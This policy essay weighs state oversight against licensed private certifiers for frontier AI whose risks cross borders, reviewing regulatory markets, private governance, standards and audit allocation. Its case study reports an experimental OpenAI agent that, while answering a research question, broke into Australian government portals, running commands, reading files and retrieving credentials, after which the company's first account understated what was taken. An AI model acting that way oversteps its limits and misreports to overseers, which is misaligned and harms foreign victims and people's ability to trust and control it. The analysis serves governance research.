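# Combining public oversight with private certification to govern transboundary risks from advanced AI

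## What is the hybrid regime, and when does an AI risk cross borders?

A hybrid regime for AI safety splits oversight of AI developers between the state and private firms. The state writes safety goals into law, decides which firms may act as certifiers, and keeps the power to punish. The certifiers examine a developer or one of its systems against stated requirements and report or certify the result. Other industries have long worked this way. Private classification societies survey ships on behalf of the states whose flags the ships fly. A company that wants to sell a pacemaker in the European Union takes it to a notified body, often a private firm, which an EU member state has designated to check products against EU law. The arrangement is new for advanced AI. California has a version in law, and a proposed federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, contains another.

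The systems at issue are the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Developers increasingly run these models as agents, which receive a goal and tools (such as a web browser or a command line) and work towards the goal through many steps without a person approving each one. A company in one country can therefore fairly easily cause harm in another without anyone intending it. A transboundary risk is one that arises from activity in one state and can cause harm in another. The hybrid regime is poorly suited to such risks because a state licenses certifiers and fines companies under its own law and on behalf of its own voters.

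### Four kinds of approval, and who does the checking

Suppose a developer adopts a rule that its agents may not send commands to computers outside the company. An *audit* examines evidence against a set of criteria, so an auditor might search six months of logs for breaches of the rule. If the auditor takes the rule as given, this is a compliance audit. A compliance audit can find no breaches even when the rule is nearly useless, for instance because the developer exempted its research models. An adequacy assessment judges whether the rule and the safeguards behind it are good enough to control the risk. This is much harder because somebody has to decide what "good enough" means.

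*Certification* is a certifier's formal statement that a developer or system meets stated requirements, usually for a particular version and a limited time. It may follow an audit, but many audits end with only a confidential report.

*Accreditation* is an assessment of the certifier. An accreditation body checks whether the certifier's staff know the subject, whether its methods are sound and whether it can resist pressure from clients, but an accredited certifier can still be wrong about a given model.

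*Licensing* is state permission for an activity that would otherwise be unlawful. In a hybrid regime, the state licenses the certifiers and may also license the developers. A certificate has legal effect only if the law makes it a condition of doing business or offers a safe harbour, which is legal protection for a developer that meets stated conditions.

It also matters who checks the system. In a first-party check, or self-assessment, the developer examines its own system. The developer knows the system best but also has the most to lose from bad news. In a second-party check, a business partner examines the system, such as a bank that tests a model before building a customer service on it. The bank may test thoroughly because its own money is at stake, but it will look for risks to itself and is unlikely to look for dangers to people abroad. In a third-party check, the examiner neither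 makes the system nor intends to use it. The examiner can be a private body or a government laboratory.

### The chain of actors

The hybrid regime links six kinds of actor. One of these, the *deployer*, is the organisation that uses a model in a product or service. A developer that runs its own model is also a deployer.

| Pair | What passes between them |
|---|---|
| Legislature and regulator | The legislature gives legal powers, safety goals and a budget; the regulator gives an account of how it used them |
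| Regulator and certifier | The regulator gives requirements, a licence and supervision, and can take the licence away; the certifier gives reports and records |
| Certifier and developer | The developer gives access to systems, documents and staff, and in many designs the fee; the certifier gives findings, and a certificate or a refusal |
| Regulator and developer | The regulator gives binding rules, orders and fines; the developer gives notice of incidents |
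| Developer and deployer | The developer gives the model, instructions and terms of use; the deployer gives payment and reports of faults |
| Deployer and affected public | The deployer gives a service, and with it some risk; the public gives custom, complaints and sometimes lawsuits |
| Affected public and legislature | The public gives votes; the legislature gives legal protection |

The regulator sees much of what happens inside the developer through the certifier's reports. If those reports are poor, the regulator's powers over the developer are much weaker in practice than they appear. Transboundary risk breaks the chain at the last row. The chain assumes that the people who may be harmed also elect the legislature, but a patient in Melbourne, for example, cannot vote in California.

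### Between the state and the industry

Under direct state regulation, the regulator employs the inspectors, while under industry self-regulation the companies write the rules, check themselves and decide what to publish. AI safety has so far stayed close to self-regulation. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how a company plans to manage the risks of more capable models. They add that most such efforts remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of the practices legal requirements.

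Under the hybrid regime, the state requires AI developers to undergo examination by private organizations. Designs vary considerably in how much they rely on the market. The most market-based is the regulatory market, in which developers must buy oversight from competing private regulators that the government licenses.

One reason to consider a hybrid regime is that the people who make the rules and the people who understand the systems work in different places. Industry built nearly 90 percent of the world's most notable AI models in 2024, up from 60 percent a year earlier, according to *Engaged, But Not Married Yet*, a policy brief from the NYU Center on International Cooperation. The brief summarizes the resulting problem as "authority defines rules, but capability determines outcomes." That diagnosis seems right, but it supports having some institution that connects the two sides, and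 a well-staffed public agency might do that as well as a private certifier. The brief does not propose a design.

Whoever does the examining takes on part of a public job, and people expect things of public authority that they don't expect of an ordinary company. A ministry deciding whether a dangerous activity may go ahead should put public safety first, treat applicants impartially, state its reasons, work in the open where it can, and accept that a court or another body may review the decision. These are public-law goals. A private consultancy normally owes its client a competent report and owes outsiders very little, and giving it an inspector's work does not by itself change that. The legislature has to write the duties into the licence or the statute and decide whether people in other countries may rely on them too.

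### Three ways across a border

In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Ha-Chi Tran (2026) of the London School of Economics defines an AI harm as cross-border if its impact, scale or chain of causes extends beyond one state's territory. This definition is broad, covering everything from a false statement about one man to a war. For certification, it is more useful to ask how the harm crosses borders, because that determines what a certifier would have to examine and where.

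**A system acts on foreign computers.** The agent runs under its developer's control and reaches those computers over the internet. Nobody in the other country has bought it, installed it or agreed to its use. The safeguards that matter are the developer's limits on what the agent can connect to, its monitoring of the agent, and its ability to stop the agent quickly. A certifier needs access to the developer to examine these safeguards. Alone, the foreign state can do little more than secure its own servers.

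An AI risk can cross borders when people abroad use a model over the internet, or when the developer publishes its weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model) and anyone can copy them. Tran imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical advice chatbot on an open model from a US developer, such as one of Meta's Llama models. If the chatbot gives wrong health information, local law can deal with the company that deployed it, but the US developer's responsibility remains unsettled. Tran also gives a smaller, real example, in which an Australian regional mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. The claim went no further, leaving open which country's courts and law should have governed it.

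A certificate gives little assurance once a model's weights have been copied abroad. It covers the model that the certifier examined, but a foreign deployer with a copy of the weights can retrain that model or remove its safeguards the next day, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

**An accident or attack spreads.** The damage starts in one place and moves through shared networks, markets or living hosts. Malicious code and engineered pathogens are the obvious cases, and Tran adds military systems that start or escalate a conflict. The evidence so far covers only the early steps. Bengio and colleagues report, based on security analyses by AI companies, that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations. They also report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices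 trying to make biological weapons. Neither finding shows a disaster crossing a border, and Tran grants that experts still dispute how likely the catastrophic cases are. If one did happen, many of the victims could live in countries with no connection to the developer, deployer or certifier.

One event can cross borders by more than one of these routes, as when an agent breaks into a foreign server and leaves behind code that spreads.

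### The Medicare portal, June 2026

There is now a real example of the first route. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that ran without the full safeguards of its public products. The company had given the model research questions to answer from published statistics, including one about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions.

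*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), from the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, gives the fullest timeline, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. The agent first tried and failed to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, at around four or five in the morning of 19 June in eastern Australia (still 18 June in the United States), it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal that the agency Services Australia runs for the national health insurance scheme. Without an account or password, the agent got the server to carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file to the server and read it back.

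OpenAI, not Australia, detected the intrusion. It did so in August, after it had begun reviewing older training runs for behaviour similar to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a US technology company. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August, and the tabled documents show that OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August. OpenAI notified Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the breach by TechRadar's count, by emailing an address where members of the public report security flaws.

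Australia caused some of the delay after that. Services Australia read the email the following afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September, but the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials didn't hear about it until nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach to reporters in New York on 23 September. He complained of OpenAI's delay and also said that investigators would ask why government systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

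OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). In its email of 10 September, it had reported no evidence that the model accessed credentials. The later statement, which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) sets out site by site, lists credentials among the data the model retrieved from Services Australia. In both accounts, OpenAI said it had found no access to individual medical records. The statement also describes activity on three other sites. At Victoria's health department, agents used an exposed access key to retrieve reporting configuration and aggregate survey statistics. A crime statistics bureau in New South Wales returned configuration data and logs in response to the model's requests. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, attempts to get past access controls failed. All of this rests largely on OpenAI's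 assessment of itself, and the correction about credentials illustrates why a victim might want someone else to investigate.

On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that he apologised and called the company's response "not good enough". He said OpenAI would now tell affected parties at once, even with partial information, and was reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025. It also now monitored models in real time during tests, with an alarm for improper contact with the internet. Kwon said this had let the company warn New South Wales of another hack within 48 hours the week before. So the agents were still getting out, though OpenAI was catching it sooner. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government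 hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him as saying that the company had not gone straight to ministers because people there "were thinking about this as a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He said OpenAI would support a mandatory disclosure framework because it would set clear expectations, whereas the company had been trying to come up with a standard for its own "voluntary actions". Anthropic, a rival developer, told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar breaches of Australian government sites and found none, which is again a self-assessment.

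In this case, the developer was American, and there was no separate deployer because it was running its own model. The legislatures best placed to set rules for its training runs were also American. The agencies whose servers were breached, and the public that relies on them, were in Australia, which had no dedicated AI safety regulator. No certifier appears in any of these accounts, and one that examined only products about to go on the market would have had no reason to examine this model.

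The government announced its response on 10 November. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by its own agencies but has not published the full review. Albanese called the incident's direct implications minor but said the next one's might not be. The Australian Federal Police had not opened a criminal investigation because it had received no formal report of a crime. The recommendations include a suggested new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models.

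ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) also reports on the planned safety regulator, which could impose significant penalties on companies that breach mandatory safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents rapidly. The AI Safety Institute, a public body, would carry out the checks, so Australia has chosen public examiners over private ones for these checks. The government expects to bring its AI standards to parliament in 2027. Meanwhile, it is encouraging AI companies to train their models in Australia because it believes this would give its authorities more access to them and influence over them.

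## Why not leave the job to the state or to the industry alone?

Australia responded to the Medicare breach by planning for public examiners. The argument for giving such work to licensed private bodies is that governments lack the expertise and speed to write technical rules for AI, while industry has both but has no authority to decide how much risk the public should bear. Private bodies licensed by the state could supply the expertise and leave that decision to the state.

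The claim about governments is empirical and has a fair amount of evidence to support it. The claim about industry is mostly a judgement about legitimacy, although it matters who actually writes industry's rules. The claim about licensed bodies is a prediction based on experience in other industries.

### How far behind are governments?

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) is the fullest academic statement of the case. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, which would have to buy oversight under their scheme. They argue that governments have a "technical deficit", meaning that the law doesn't specify in operational terms how a system must perform. Under Canada's toy rules, by contrast, a soft toy fails if its fabric, held at 45 degrees, ignites within a second of touching a flame and the flame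 then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. Western AI rules have nothing comparable. The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce risks, but it doesn't define how much risk is acceptable or how to measure it.

*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025), a defence of voluntary standards, gives the best examples of slowness. EU officials spent more than a year drafting the AI Act on the assumption that each AI system would serve one purpose, and had to rework the draft when ChatGPT appeared. The Act also identifies the riskiest general-purpose models partly by how much computation was used to train them, as did SB 1047, a Californian safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. A few months after the veto, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, which reportedly matched advanced Western models with considerably less computation. Officials could have changed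 either threshold, but only through formal procedures. As for expertise, Mueller and Yoo report that people with new doctorates in AI can earn as much as $800,000 in the private sector.

This is good evidence that a number written into a statute becomes outdated, but weaker evidence against regulators as such. By 2024, a Chinese standards committee had turned the country's 2023 rules on generative AI into numerical tests. A model must refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it should refuse, and at most 5 percent of those it should answer. Hadfield and Clark, who report this, add that nobody knows how the tests affect the quality and cost of the systems. Still, a state can evidently produce technical detail quickly when it wants to. Governments may also be able to hire the experts they need. Dean Ball, whose proposal for private governance is discussed below, concedes that the British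 and American AI safety institutes have by most accounts recruited able experts, so he leaves hiring off his list of problems peculiar to government.

Developers don't always know what their own technology is doing, either. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to notice that its own agent had broken into the Medicare portal. Mueller and Yoo find it hard to imagine private developers being caught off guard by advances they made themselves, but a surprise like OpenAI's matters more for safety than being surprised by a rival's clever training method.

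### What is wrong with industry's own rules?

When governments need technical detail, they usually turn to standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Hadfield and Clark argue that this creates a "democratic deficit", because it hands political choices to people whom no voter can remove. Engineers dominate ISO's technical committees, and most of them work for the companies that will adopt the standards. The public can't easily read the results. The two authors paid about $2,500 for 14 AI standards, under a licence that forbade them to share the documents. (In Europe this may change, since the EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that the public must have free access to standards on which EU law relies.)

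The standards also leave the hardest question, whether a company's objectives are good enough, to the company itself. ISO/IEC 42001, the main standard for managing AI, requires a business to set its own AI policy and objectives, document its work, and check that work against them. An outsider can use this for a compliance audit, but it is little help with an adequacy assessment because the standard has no criteria for judging the objectives themselves.

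Hadfield and Clark accept that engineers can write the rules in some cases. Steam boilers on American riverboats kept exploding in the early nineteenth century, and in 1836 the private Franklin Institute produced safety standards for them. Hadfield and Clark say democratic oversight seems unnecessary there because everybody agrees that boilers shouldn't explode. Discrimination is different because people disagree about what counts as unfair, and societies settle the matter through legislation and courts.

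The distinction is sound, but it is awkward to apply to catastrophic risks. Nobody favours engineered pandemics or agents breaking into foreign hospitals, so perhaps engineers could write those standards too. But people who share these goals still disagree about how much delay and expense to accept for a lower risk, and a company that profits from an early release will choose a different limit from a stranger who bears the risk. The premise therefore holds in a narrower form. A public body needs to set the tolerable level of risk, while engineers can design most of the tests.

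### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark first published their solution as a preprint in December 2019. Under their proposal, the government sets the outcomes it wants, either as numbers (such as an accident rate for self-driving cars) or as principles. It licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits. Every developer in the field must sign a contract with one of these regulators and can switch to another. The private regulator decides how to achieve the outcomes. It can write rules, inspect and impose fines, or build software that monitors its clients' systems continuously. The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that falls short.

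Their most developed example concerns biological weapons. The government announces a date by which each frontier model developer must have hired a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find out what harm a malicious user could do with it. A public expert group decides who gets a licence. At first it has only a general principle, roughly that the company's work should justify high confidence that a model doesn't help non-state actors produce toxins for terrorism. The group judges what "high confidence" means, gives early guidance to applicants, re-examines licensed companies often and replaces the principle with more specific requirements as it learns.

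The market is meant to attract money and talent. Hadfield and Clark think that investors will pay for better oversight technology if developers have to buy it, and that engineers will leave AI companies to build it. They also think government employees lack the incentives and support to invent such technology, but they offer little evidence for this. Their closest precedent is finance, where private firms built software to help banks meet heavy new reporting duties after the 2008 crisis. But those firms were mostly automating rules that regulators had already written. In a regulatory market, the private firm would have the much harder job of turning a broad public goal into technical requirements.

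The scheme works best where the government can count the outcomes it cares about. If one private regulator's clients have twice as many car crashes as other regulators' clients, officials can see that without understanding how the regulator works. With bioterrorism there may be no events to count, so the expert group has to judge the quality of the testing itself, which requires much of the expertise that the government supposedly lacks. Mueller and Yoo make a similar complaint about all regulation by results, because the risks of AI often can't be measured the way air pollution can.

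Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this dependence on a competent state. They discuss two disasters in which governments had relied on private judgement. Before the 2008 crisis, credit rating agencies had legal protection from liability for their errors, and no government body formally oversaw them. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the US aviation regulator had too little money to supervise the manufacturer's certification of its own aircraft, as government inspectors had repeatedly warned. They conclude that the state must fund its supervision properly and hire its own technical staff. That is surely right, but it means the hybrid can reduce the state's shortage of expertise without eliminating it.

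They also hope for savings, since a government might supervise five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. This could well be true for businesses that use AI in hiring or lending. But perhaps a dozen developers work at the frontier, so the government would save little there, and the authors themselves warn that a field with only two or three companies can't support a competitive market of regulators.

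They propose to govern risks that cross borders through private regulators, which can work in many countries at once. In one example, seven private regulators check facial recognition systems by different methods, and each country licenses those whose methods it trusts. A company then picks a regulator licensed in the countries where it wants to sell, so governments don't have to agree on standards with each other. This gives a country power over companies that want to sell there, but it would not have given Australia power over the experimental model that entered the Medicare portal, because OpenAI wasn't selling that model to anyone.

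### Ball's optional version

In a regulatory market, oversight is mandatory for developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) takes much of its inspiration from Hadfield and Clark but makes participation voluntary. Ball wrote it while a fellow at Fathom, a US organisation that advocates independent verification organizations (IVOs), the state-approved certifiers under Californian law. He says the views are his own.

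A government commission licenses private bodies, and each body publishes technical standards for safety and security. A developer may apply to one of them for certification, and the body then audits the developer once a year. In return, the developer gets a safe harbour from tort liability, which is legal responsibility for compensating injured people. The protection covers harm that other people cause by misusing the developer's models. It lapses if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

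Suppose a customer uses a certified model to defraud thousands of people. The victims can sue the fraudster, if they can find him, but they can't sue the developer for ordinary carelessness in its safeguards. Ball defends this protection by comparing AI with telephones and electricity, whose providers aren't liable for crimes their customers commit. He argues that intelligence has even more uses than electricity, so a developer could face claims over almost any human activity. He also fears that randomly chosen juries would end up setting the first real safety standards for AI through a series of odd cases. Advocates of liability can answer that bystanders never agreed to give up the right to sue, and that negligence law exists to discourage ordinary carelessness. Some would keep the lawsuits and make developers insure against them. Ball leaves room for compromise, such as ending the protection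 above a set amount of damage, for instance $500 million, or having a certificate create only a presumption of reasonable care that a victim may rebut.

| | Hadfield and Clark | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsion | Developers must buy oversight from a licensed private regulator | Developers choose whether to seek certification |
| Incentive | Permission to operate in the market | Protection from lawsuits over misuse by others |
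| Sanction on the developer | Fines or requirements from the private regulator, backed by the state | Loss of the certificate and its legal protection |
| Sanction on the private body | The state restricts, suspends or revokes its licence | The state revokes its licence, and all its clients lose their protection |
| Who sets the goals | Government sets outcomes | Private bodies write standards; government checks their competence and conduct |

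An optional scheme will probably attract developers that already take care, since certification requires little extra work from them. A developer with poor safeguards, or one that doesn't expect to lose in court, can stay out and remain under existing law. Ball sees the choice as a useful test of whether his system is better than the ordinary liability system. But developers would be the ones choosing, and they might prefer whichever system is more lenient.

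Ball's sanction against lax certifiers gives careful developers a reason to avoid a certifier with a bad reputation. If one client of a lenient certifier causes a major harm, the commission can close the certifier and strip every other client of its protection too. Ball calls the sanction blunt, and a commission might hesitate to use it against a certifier that covers half the industry.

The Medicare breach shows a strength of his design. He wants certifiers to examine the whole company, including its internal models and research practices, because individual models change almost weekly. Such a certifier would have had reason to look at an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release. The safe harbour also wouldn't have protected OpenAI, since it excludes harm from a developer's own use of its models.

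The last row of the table matters most for the argument about authority. Under Hadfield and Clark's scheme, elected governments decide what oversight should achieve. Ball would not give his commission broad power to make rules, because he worries about political interference. Lawmakers could set numerical targets later if they wanted to, but until they do, his scheme provides expertise and only partial public control.

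### Why not a public agency?

If the state has to employ experts anyway, those experts could do the examining. A public agency would license the most capable models, or the companies that build them, and could refuse a license without fear of losing clients. It could use classified intelligence about what attackers are trying to do, and it would answer to ministers and courts for its decisions. If something went wrong, it would be clear who was responsible. The UK government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 partly because it believed governments should provide publicly accountable evaluations, though it gave the institute no power to make developers take part.

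Ball makes the most detailed case against such an agency. AI threatens the income of teachers, lawyers, doctors, media companies and many others, and a single regulator gives them all one place to lobby. They might, for example, persuade it to require licensed professionals to review the output of any AI system that competes with them. He also doubts that Congress would pay for the agency. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls on advanced chips. The controls have often had bipartisan support, yet the bureau is underfunded and runs on outdated computer systems. Finally, he thinks companies would share sensitive information more readily with a neutral private body than with an agency that might use it against them.

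The lobbying argument supports a narrow mandate more than it supports private examiners. A legislature could confine an agency to severe risks, much as Ball would confine his commission, and he grants that interest groups will pressure any regulator of AI. The funding argument is stronger, although a legislature can charge developers for public inspections as easily as it can make them pay a certifier. Ball himself observes that so few companies build frontier systems that the law can keep track of them without a huge increase in state capacity, which is a strong argument for a public agency.

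The remaining arguments against relying on a single public agency concern speed and variety. An agency that had to approve every significant update would either delay the updates or approve them without much thought. If its method missed a type of risk, it would miss it in every developer's model, whereas several private bodies might try different methods. The agency could reduce these problems by licensing companies instead of individual models and by commissioning outside testers, but it would then begin to resemble a hybrid system.

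### Could voluntary standards be enough?

Mueller and Yoo would rely mainly on voluntary standards that companies, academics and civil society groups write together. They call this a "second-best" solution and ask critics to compare it with how governments actually work. Industry capture, for instance, is not unique to standards bodies, because large companies also dominate consultations on government rules.

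Competition among users can find technical solutions that a committee might miss. The evidence for this comes mostly from the history of the internet. In the 1980s many governments backed a network design that ISO had planned in advance, but it was too complicated and lost to protocols that engineers had already shown to work. Wi-Fi beat Bluetooth as the way to connect devices to a local network because it had better range and speed. Many people had not predicted that outcome.

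The best argument for using standards to manage transboundary risk is that they can protect people across borders. If a developer in California adopts a strict standard for what its agents can connect to, the standard also protects servers in Melbourne that no Californian official has a duty to monitor. Governments would need years to agree on the same rule by treaty.

But a company that ignores the Wi-Fi standard gets a product that won't connect, whereas a company that ignores a standard for containing its agents saves money, and the damage may fall on strangers. Mueller and Yoo admit that some safety standards bring costs without an immediate benefit to the companies that adopt them. They expect other pressures to encourage adoption. Companies fear bad publicity, and courts may treat a widely accepted standard as evidence of what reasonable care requires. The US Federal Trade Commission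 can act against companies that falsely claim to follow a standard. Above all, governments may impose harsher rules if voluntary efforts fail.

All of these pressures except publicity come from the state. So the disagreement with supporters of a hybrid is partly about whether the state should require an examination beforehand or wait to see what goes wrong. Waiting is reasonable when harms are small and easy to trace, but much less so when the victims live abroad and may not know for months that anything happened, as in the Medicare case.

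Standards bodies can also declare a consensus over a minority's objections, because consensus doesn't require unanimity. In an example from Mueller and Yoo, civil society groups make up 15 percent of a body's participants, and most of them object to a decision. The body could still declare a consensus if nearly everyone else agreed and it had made a genuine effort to resolve the objections. Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring consensus within each group of stakeholders, which would help if those groups can afford to attend.

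### Does private oversight keep the state weak?

Critics of delegation worry that if private bodies do all the examining, public officials will never learn how to do it, and after ten years the regulator won't be able to tell a good report from a bad one. Legislators may also decide that a private scheme has dealt with the problem and drop the binding law they were considering. Mueller and Yoo treat this second effect as a benefit, because companies that want to avoid heavier regulation have a reason to adopt rigorous standards. But this only works while companies believe heavier regulation is a real threat, and they have little reason to believe it if the government has no staff who understand AI and no bill in preparation.

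Supporters of the hybrid can reasonably reply that a statute forcing developers to undergo examination is itself binding law, and that many countries would otherwise have no examination at all. Hadfield and Clark add that several private regulators would give the government several sources of information about the industry, and that each would have a motive to expose rivals who cheat. These points answer the worry about forestalling law better than the worry about capacity. Officials can learn from reports only if they can check a few of them, so the government would need to keep some examiners of its own. The reply is also much weaker for Ball's version, in which developers can decline to take part.

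How a private scheme influences a government seems to depend on who builds it and why. In *Governing AI through ethical standards*, Auld, Casovan and colleagues (2022) draw on the history of private governance in other fields to describe three pathways. Private actors can "oppose and fend off" the state, using their own scheme as a reason for it to keep out. They can "engage and push", building standards in the hope that public policy will adopt them. Or they can "lead and inspire", showing that something is possible before any government has asked for it. Auld and colleagues judged at the time that AI ethics standards mostly followed the second pathway.

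The examples above fit fairly well. The companies that Mueller and Yoo describe, which adopt standards to avoid regulation, are fending off the state. The Franklin Institute led with its boiler standards. Fathom is pushing when it asks legislatures to recognise IVOs. However, motives can be mixed, and a scheme can change direction after it becomes law. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, long wanted to leave AI rules to industry, but in 2024 he supported a market in AI testing companies. He may have changed his mind about regulation or found a form of it that industry could accept.

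Ball's safe harbour could shift in this way. Developers might at first accept tougher standards in exchange for legal protection, which would help tighten policy. Once they had that protection, they would have something valuable to defend. His commission couldn't raise the required level of safety by rule, so a legislature that wanted more would have to pass a new law over the objections of companies already certified.

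## Which tasks should the state keep, and which can private certifiers do?

Overseeing an AI developer involves several jobs, which a legislature could assign to different bodies. The state should keep the jobs that involve deciding how much risk other people must live with or forcing a company to do something. Routine examination involves neither and needs many skilled people, so there is a stronger case for giving it to private certifiers.

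| Job | Who should do it | What is lost if certifiers do it alone | What is lost if the state does it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting acceptable risk | Legislature and regulator, with technical advice | People who bear the risk have no say in it | Targets may be too vague to test |
| Writing test methods | Certifiers and developers draft; regulator approves | Certifiers may favour tests their clients can pass | Tests become outdated, and every model gets the same ones |
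| Licensing certifiers | Regulator | Nobody outside the industry can remove a lax certifier | Little, if officials can judge technical work |
| Testing models | Public examiners for the most dangerous abilities; certifiers for standard tests | Testers lack secret intelligence, and officials never learn to test | Developers wait longer, and fewer people invent new methods |
| Checking security and governance | Certifiers, with public spot checks | Officials don't see how the company works | Scarce public experts spend their time on paperwork |
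| Deciding on deployment | Developer, unless the regulator objects | A company with a client to please grants permission for the public | Approvals become slow or careless |
| Investigating incidents | Public investigators independent of the regulator | A certifier may have to investigate its own mistake | Little, if investigators can hire outside experts |
| Punishing or stopping a developer | Regulator and courts | The developer has no public hearing or appeal | Officials may act later than a certifier who is already inside the company |

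A single test can involve both technical and political decisions. Suppose a certifier writes 100 questions about growing and handling a dangerous pathogen. Biologists can judge whether the questions are realistic, but someone must also decide whether a developer may release a model that answers 20 of them correctly. That decision depends on how much risk is acceptable, so the regulator should set the pass mark even if the certifier writes the rest of the test.

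The law can also unintentionally let certifiers decide which models reach the public. This happens if a developer may release any model that has a certificate, even if the statute reserves the decision for the regulator. To avoid this, the law could require the certifier's report to be sent to the regulator and allow the release unless the regulator objects within, say, 30 days. The same rule should cover experimental models with internet access, including those not meant for release, such as the OpenAI model that entered the Medicare portal.

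Certifiers may notice a danger before officials do. They should have to report it at once, and they can suspend a certificate they issued without anyone's permission. An order to shut down a model is more serious because it could ruin a company, so it should come from a public body whose decisions the company can challenge in court.

### What nine other industries do

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) is the most systematic attempt to work out who should examine AI developers. It compares nine existing inspection systems, eight in the United States and one in the EU. For each, it records who develops the audit method, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

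They then rated each industry as low, medium or high on seven factors. Four make up what they call *criticality*: how uncertain the risks are, how badly outsiders could be hurt, how much it costs to check a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. The other three are how much a few companies dominate the market, how rare the necessary skills are, and how much attention the public pays. Most measures are indirect. For instance, they used salaries to estimate how rare the skills are, and the number of Google News results to estimate public attention.

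The table lists the cases from the most public involvement to the least. The last column shows how many officials each system would have if its industry were the size of the US generative AI industry in 2024, which the study puts at $25 billion in revenue. The study's staffing comparison leaves out two of the cases.

| Case | Average rating (1 = low, 3 = high) | Public audit staff | Staff if scaled to a $25 billion industry |
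|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.66 | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aircraft | 2.43 | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices and software | 2.29 | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 2.00 | – | – |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.86 | – | – |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.86 | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | Under 30 | Under 30 |
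| Credit ratings | 1.50 | 30 | Under 30 |

Public bodies generally do more of the work where criticality and market concentration are high. Officials take part in all three stages of the audit for aircraft, while for radio devices private auditors collect and judge the evidence and officials only check the auditors.

Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into a three-step procedure. A government first asks how critical an audit is. The developer shouldn't choose the auditor unless the risks are well understood and the test is standardised. The government then asks who has the staff, skills and access to do the audit efficiently, or could acquire them. Private firms are better suited to large numbers of audits, as long as the audits don't require sensitive information. Finally, the government picks a type of auditor: a public body, an outsider appointed by a public body, an outsider chosen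 by the developer, or the developer's own staff.

A private firm is suitable for checking whether a developer has written down its emergency procedures. The method is familiar, the documents would be of little use to a terrorist, and one or two people can do the work in a few weeks. The procedure assigns to a public body, or to experts it appoints, a test in which chemists and engineers try to get a model to help with a nerve agent, partly by examining the model's inner workings. This test has no standard method, and an attacker could learn from the results what to ask.

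The study therefore recommends that public bodies take part directly in testing for critical risks wherever the tests need more than the "black-box" access an ordinary user has, whether that is full access to a model's inner workings ("white-box") or something in between ("grey-box"). The testing team could include outside experts and senior staff from the developer. Private firms could do the governance audits, most security audits and simple black-box tests, subject to public accreditation and penalties for poor work.

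This is a sensible division, but the numerical ratings make the evidence for it look stronger than it is. Stein and colleagues record how industries arrange their audits, not whether the arrangements work. They assume that a system will be effective if its auditors suit its risks, and acknowledge that they didn't test this. The ratings are also rough. For example, they describe information about radio devices as less sensitive in the main text but rate it as highly sensitive in the appendix. Advanced AI scores from 1.7 to 2.86 depending on the assumptions, which places it below power grids at the low end and above nuclear plants at the high end. Someone who thinks AI risks are modest could use the same procedure to assign nearly all the work to private firms.

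I would move one task from the private side to the public side.

Checking whether a foreign intelligence service could steal a model's weights depends on secret knowledge of what that service can do, and a list of the weaknesses would also be a target for theft. Stein and colleagues recognise that this can make security audits sensitive, and they leave some audits out of the private market.

Their cases also suggest that direct public oversight should come first. In aviation, health care and several kinds of cybersecurity, officials learned from years of access to companies, wrote clearer guidelines, and gradually let private auditors take over some of the work. If a government starts by licensing certifiers, its officials miss those years of learning.

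### Do public institutes have enough people?

Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU may need hundreds of audit staff if AI turns out to be highly critical. They call this a rough first estimate. The scaled figures in the table deserve particular caution because the nuclear figure is scaled from about 40 people who oversee a market worth well under $1 billion. The method also ties staff to revenue, so the estimate would double if developers doubled their sales of the same models.

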